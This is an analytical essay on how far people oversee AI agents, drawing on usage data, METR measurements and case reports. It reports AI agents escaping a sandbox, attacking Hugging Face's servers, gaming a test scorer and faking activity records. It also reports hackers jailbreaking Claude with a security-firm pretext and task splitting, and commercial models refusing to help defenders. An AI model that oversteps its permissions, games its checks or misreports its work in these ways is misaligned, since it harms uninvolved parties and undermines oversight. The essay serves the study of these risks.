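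That is plausible, but the interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they appear. Experienced users may give Claude longer tasks, which allow more chances to interrupt. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of these seem to be attempts to stop a dangerous action.

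The API data cover more kinds of work. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8%, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower for harder work, at 67% for the most complex tasks and 87% for the simplest.

Claude made these judgements itself, and Anthropic can't see what customers do outside the API, so a person might check work that looks unsupervised. Conversely, a person who appears in the record may not be paying attention. A survey from outside Anthropic points in the same direction. Stein cites it as finding that 68% of people who deploy agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

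### Who decides what to do

People can also direct an agent in ways other than approving its steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction usually set off about ten actions, but occasionally more than a hundred.

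This division of labour fits the view that people remain in charge, but it doesn't settle much about risk. The firm with the £24,000 invoice had made every planning decision, and it still lost control of the payment when its agent made the execution decision to split the invoice. The study also left out non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs without a person in the conversation. Anthropic calls that a substantial share of activity, and people presumably make the fewest decisions there while the work is under way.

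How much people let Claude do on its own depends greatly on how they reach it. In the November 2025 data for its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that slightly more than half of conversations in its chat app were collaborative, while people using the API mostly delegated whole tasks. An API customer may set up a program once and let it send Claude thousands of tasks, so that a person chooses the kind of work but not each task.

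Anthropic let Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab design its own study of conversations in the company's records from April and May 2026. People set the direction in nearly three quarters of the conversations, but in over half they delegated something consequential, meaning that it affected others or was hard to undo. They often did this when they wanted legal or financial guidance. The lab was free to publish unwelcome findings, but it relied on Claude to classify the conversations and never saw them itself.

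Scientists also seem to choose their research questions largely without AI. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, a Chinese news report on another Anthropic study, gives figures for 207,000 research sessions in August and September 2026. Generating ideas and hypotheses accounted for 4.2% of sessions in Claude's general apps and 2.1% in Claude Code, although researchers spend about 7.1% of their working time on it. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of sessions in the general apps and 48.1% in Claude Code, compared with 27.6% of researchers' working time.

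### Where people delegate most

AI Futures Project fears that the danger lies mainly with AI companies, governments and armed forces. If so, averages across all users can hide it. These records don't list governments or armed forces separately, but they do contain some information about AI companies.

Programmers are still the main users of AI agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. According to Federal Reserve figures, most firms hadn't adopted AI of any kind by late 2025.

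This concentration is a reason to expect slow change in the economy. It is less reassuring about existential risk, because building AI is largely software work and AI that speeds up AI research is central to the *AI 2027* scenario.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research Claude does. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without a person. At AL4, the AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of the work was at AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, a range that includes close collaboration, and none was at AL5.

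Although an AL4 system "leads", a person still gives the instruction, so the system resembles a trusted employee more than a research director. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* describes a study conducted inside Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. METR found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants and that progress didn't yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. It also estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and credited roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Readers can't verify much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

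People can therefore choose every project and still have less time to notice a problem in one model before the next arrives. They also see little of what the agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor screened every action beforehand. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, in The Business Times, reports that the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. That comes to over 21,000 blocked actions out of more than a billion decisions that month. Mint adds that a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

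Yet the agents also wait for human input during about 80% of their session time, according to an Anthropic finding cited in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Some of that may be agents that finished in the evening and sat idle until morning. Still, the figure fits the account in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that human review of code has become the constraint on the company's work. That gives Anthropic a reason to review less, which is the pressure Gwern expected.

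So people do seem to delegate unusually much to AI in one of the areas that the risk argument singles out, at least at Anthropic. It is much less clear how far this holds at other AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking several things, including whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps up with its speed.

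### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's 50% time horizon, the most widely quoted measure of AI autonomy, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. It doesn't really measure autonomy. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

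By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of nearly five hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's figure for the later Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

The uncertainty is large even below that limit. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. The upper bound for Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

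Anthropic describes the result for Mythos Preview as how long the model "could work", a reading METR explicitly rejects. The hours describe how hard a task is for a person, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Easy tasks also don't add up to a long one. If a clerk needs three minutes to pay an invoice, an agent that pays 400 invoices overnight has done twenty hours of the clerk's work, but METR would count this as a three-minute task done 400 times.

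METR also chooses every task, states it clearly and defines success in advance. The result therefore reflects capability, which Feng and colleagues distinguish from autonomy. A longer horizon makes it more tempting to delegate a whole project, and it would make an agent with bad aims more dangerous. But it doesn't show that an agent has such aims, or that anyone has stopped supervising it.

### Whether people are approving fewer steps

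Those who argue that human use determines what AI does can fairly say that people still assign most of the work. Their opponents might answer that people increasingly let AI take individual steps without approval. The auto-approval figures don't quite establish this, because they compare new users with experienced ones. If enough new users joined, the share of sessions with manual approval could rise even while every user used manual approval less often.

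Better evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. From 14 August, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, so users who want to approve each step now have to opt in.

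The claim is therefore right for Claude Code. The change no longer depends on each user's growing trust, because Anthropic made the choice for most of them. We don't know whether the claim holds for agents in other kinds of work. The 73% figure for human involvement in API calls comes from a single measurement, with no earlier figure to compare it with.

The approvals may also have given little protection. Users approved 97% of requests to run a command, but this is weak evidence because most commands are probably harmless. When Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was clearly dangerous, however, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about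 the damage, and Anthropic published the result to justify its new default. Even so, the result supports the worry that people who must approve everything stop reading the requests.

People were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented. If that reflects real attention, a firm might keep more control if its clerk questions the agent's plan than if she clicks through four hundred payments.

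The same records suggest that approval shouldn't be treated as authorisation. Even when a person was there to approve their actions, agents sometimes took seriously harmful steps that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, and found such steps in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. The two groups of sessions may have involved different work, so the gap doesn't prove that the check is safer.

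## Case reports: who was acting in the incidents of 2025 and 2026

Real incidents mix human and machine decisions. If a clerk approves an agent's dangerous command without reading it, for example, both the clerk and the agent contribute to the damage. To separate their roles, one can ask who set the goal, who granted access, who chose the harmful step, what anyone had forbidden, who could have stopped the agent, and when they noticed.

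### A spying campaign with people in charge

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic was confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. The hackers got into a few of the targets.

The hackers chose the targets and built the system that ran Claude. Anthropic estimated that Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six decisions per target, such as whether to move from scouting a target to breaking in. Anthropic's rules forbid this use, but the hackers got around them by telling Claude that it worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and by splitting the job into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and closed the accounts as it found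 them.

Most of Claude's actions were unsupervised, but they served the aim its users had given it, so this was misuse. The 80% to 90% figure is the company's own estimate of something hard to define, and it measures how much of the work Claude did, not who controlled the operation. The hackers chose the targets, and they had to check Claude's results because it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that turned out not to work.

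### The test that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a hidden string of characters. The instructions told each agent to use only that flaw and said that any other method would fail. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, as AISI did in its tests. It ran each agent in a sandbox that should have blocked access to the internet and to other agents.

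However, the agents all fetched software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another. On 8 July an agent that had concluded its exercise was impossible left a request for help there, and others began to reply. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board by 13 July. They found that about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

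The agents expected Hugging Face to hold material about their test. They found login details that people had accidentally left in public, and combined these with flaws in the company's systems to get further in. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Within 13 hours of taking over a single process, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds.

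Hugging Face detected the intrusion, partly using its own AI, and had shut the agents out by 13 July. Three days later, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous agent system had driven "end to end". The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It reported the attack to the police, and supposed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model without any. It could tell that no person was typing the commands, but it did not know who was behind the attack or whether anyone had intended it.

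Safeguards on other companies' models also hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the models refused because the material looked like hacking. Its staff had to use GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people with AI to keep up with AI alone, and Hugging Face's staff did, but only after finding a model that would help.

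### How the agents chose a target

Nobody at OpenAI named Hugging Face as a target. One agent asked the others for a way into a restricted dataset there. On 10 July, another agent found working logins and posted them. Early the next morning, it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private information. Hundreds of agents then stopped their other work and joined in.

Many of the agents were following directions from other agents. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had at some point received work from it, directly or through others. Feng and colleagues allow for this situation, in which an agent's "user" is another AI.

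The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." This contradicts an account in Fortune (2026), published before the investigators' report, which suggested that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which may well be true, but it still gained access it wasn't authorised to have.

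A few agents showed restraint. One called the attack malicious and did not take part. Another proposed using a hijacked account to email a dataset's owner, but asked the board first. An agent that had itself done much to gain access to Hugging Face vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it.

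No agent is known to have told a person what was going on, and the investigators searched and found at most six that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job. One correctly observed that there was no user to notify, because OpenAI had set up the test to run without anyone in the conversation.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. For about 60, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30, it was to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlap. Both accounts agree the agents were trying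 to get a passing score without doing the exercise as set.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden string for any exercise. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI ran no such check. Much of the attack was therefore an attempt to get past a check that did not exist, and someone who knew how the scoring worked would have had no reason to expect such an attempt.

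Impossible exercises were an important cause. In OpenAI's own runs, 198 of the 898 exercises (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents also worked longer on hard exercises, and OpenAI found that longer reasoning raised the chance of joining the board. Removing the impossible exercises would help with this test, but ordinary work also contains impossible requests, such as paying a supplier whose account no longer exists.

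Training had made the problem worse. OpenAI found cases in which its scoring had unintentionally rewarded models for getting round obstacles. One model was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. Another gave itself control of a computer to change the time on a social media post. This behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

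The incident is also relevant to instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents, 66 expressed a general interest in more infrastructure or credentials, often without a clear idea of how these would help. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done, though all the fakes that the investigators noticed were small trials. The agents said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and they seldom wrote about hiding from people.

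The pattern differs from the usual story on self-preservation. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help others. The first agent on the main board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same exercise and more time left. This fits the theory better than it may seem to, because the theory treats survival only as a means, and these agents gave it up when doing so better served the shared project.

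The agents' readiness to help one another is harder to trace to the assignment. OpenAI had told each agent to solve its own exercise, and nobody had asked it to give up its own chances to help the others. OpenAI thinks the tendency came from training in which models worked together through an official tool. It had already appeared in May, in training tasks unrelated to hacking. In one of them, an agent that was missing a file of protein data left a note asking whether any other agent had it.

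Helping other agents is a better candidate for a goal of the models' own than anything in the controlled experiments, because it recurred across different jobs and no developer or user had set it. But many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. They may also have mistaken other agents' requests for instructions, in which case they were obeying the wrong party rather than pursuing a goal of their own. Even if the goal was real, it was only to help other agents pass a test.

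### The warnings at OpenAI

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), summarizing part of OpenAI's report, says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The dates come from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What people could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response still didn't grasp the importance of the messages in early July |
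| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents that were scanning OpenAI's research network during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The software store had crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it, closed the gaps it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
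| 19–20 July | A new alert showed agents inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the test and found stolen Hugging Face credentials, which revealed the connection |

OpenAI therefore had a clear chance to stop the run two weeks before the break-in and another a few days before it. It recognised its own agents' part in the attack a week after Hugging Face had ended it. In the meantime, agents from a different unreleased model had found material the earlier agents left behind and used it to regain control of the store.

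The same questions give quite different answers for the two attacks.

| Question | Spying campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The hackers | OpenAI, which wanted the agents to solve hacking exercises |
| Who granted access? | The hackers gave Claude tools; the victims granted nothing | OpenAI granted a sandbox and a software store; the agents took the rest |
| Who chose the harmful steps? | The hackers chose the targets and the main stages, and Claude most steps in between | The agents |
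| What was forbidden? | Anthropic's rules banned the whole campaign | Any method except the assigned flaw |
| Who could have stopped it? | The hackers at any stage, or Anthropic by closing accounts | OpenAI's staff, or Hugging Face by shutting the agents out |
| When did someone notice? | Anthropic in mid-September | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 20 July |

### What the investigators could not establish

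METR had published a list of questions that an independent investigation should answer after such an incident. The Decoder reports that they included whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days at OpenAI, and their agreement with the company excluded those three questions.

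OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch Sol lying, but they found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them. In one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. This is a real instance of the problem of the auditor whose assistant runs on the same model as the payment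 agent.

They also don't know why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. They suspect that an outside process ended the runs, in which case one of the most effective interventions may have been accidental.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic's models entered the systems of three real organisations in 2026, during hacking tests that a configuration error had connected to the real internet. Here too the developer set the goal and the model chose the steps, and none of the organisations had consented. OpenAI's agents, however, had to get out of their sandbox, and many noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Claude already had internet access because of the configuration error, and its instructions wrongly described the systems around it as fake. Claude still intruded on real systems, but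 mostly because of these human errors.

That excuse gets weaker as the model keeps finding live websites and real people's names, which give it reason to doubt what it was told. A careful model would stop and ask. Human error therefore explains this case better than it explains the Hugging Face attack, but it doesn't completely excuse the model.

### Two readings of the same break-in

The Hugging Face attack is what people who worry about loss of control would expect. Agents with an ordinary goal met an obstacle, went past their limits, gathered access and harmed people who had nothing to do with the test. No person directed those steps. In its summary, OpenAI calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

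People who think that how humans use AI determines the outcome can cite almost every earlier stage as evidence. OpenAI trained a model to be extremely persistent, rewarded some of its shortcuts, gave it impossible hacking exercises, removed its usual safeguards and put thousands of copies beside a shared store that had already failed once. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter makes roughly this argument in its September 2026 reassessment.

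OpenAI's later experiments give this second view some support. When the company ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. A drop that large would mean that the conditions people chose mattered a great deal. The company also says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These results are preliminary and come from the company itself, and it is easier to design monitoring that would catch a breach after the breach has happened.

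Up to this point the two readings are compatible, because one describes who chose the steps and the other who created the conditions. People can be legally responsible for an act they didn't direct. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but still predicts questions about liability. A court could hold OpenAI responsible for all the stolen files without showing that anyone at the company had steered the agents towards them.

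The readings do conflict over the claim that AI has effects only where people deploy it and give it access. Hugging Face hadn't deployed these agents, and nobody had given them access to its servers. They obtained access themselves, and this is the only kind of unauthorised action that makes the claim false. The weaker claim that people could still withdraw access remains true. Hugging Face did so within days, and OpenAI later shut the research model down.

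If carelessness was the main cause, ordinary care should make such incidents rare. OpenAI did take some care on 5 and 6 July, when it rebuilt the software store and closed the gaps it knew about. Less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store went online, agents reached the internet again by another route. That counts against the idea that patching known holes is enough. It is weaker evidence against control in general, since OpenAI had let the agents keep using a shared store and had not understood how they were cooperating. After 20 July it removed the store from the test environment and stopped the model. Whether people will take such drastic measures early enough, when doing so sets back their own research, depends on companies as much as on AI.

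### How far a few incidents can be generalised

These attacks came to light because somebody detected them and decided to publish. The published cases leave out incidents that nobody noticed or that companies kept to themselves, as well as the many tests in which nothing happened. The companies whose models were involved also wrote much of the evidence. Such cases can't be used to estimate how often agents exceed their limits.

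The Hugging Face attack at least allows a rough estimate of what share of the agents were involved. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were probably no more than about 6% of them. Once an agent had been on the board for a few hours, it was very likely to join the attack. But the agents were mostly copies of one model reading one another's messages, so the 700 participants amount to far fewer than 700 independent cases. These figures don't apply to a firm's payment agent, which has a different job, keeps its safeguards and normally has no message board where other agents urge it on.

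The incident is even more limited as evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and although they damaged a company's security, they didn't set out to harm anyone physically. When Hugging Face cut them off, some tried their expired credentials, noted that these no longer worked and waited. People therefore didn't have to defeat a system that persisted after being cut off. The incident also doesn't show that they would have succeeded, since OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that the agents were its own.
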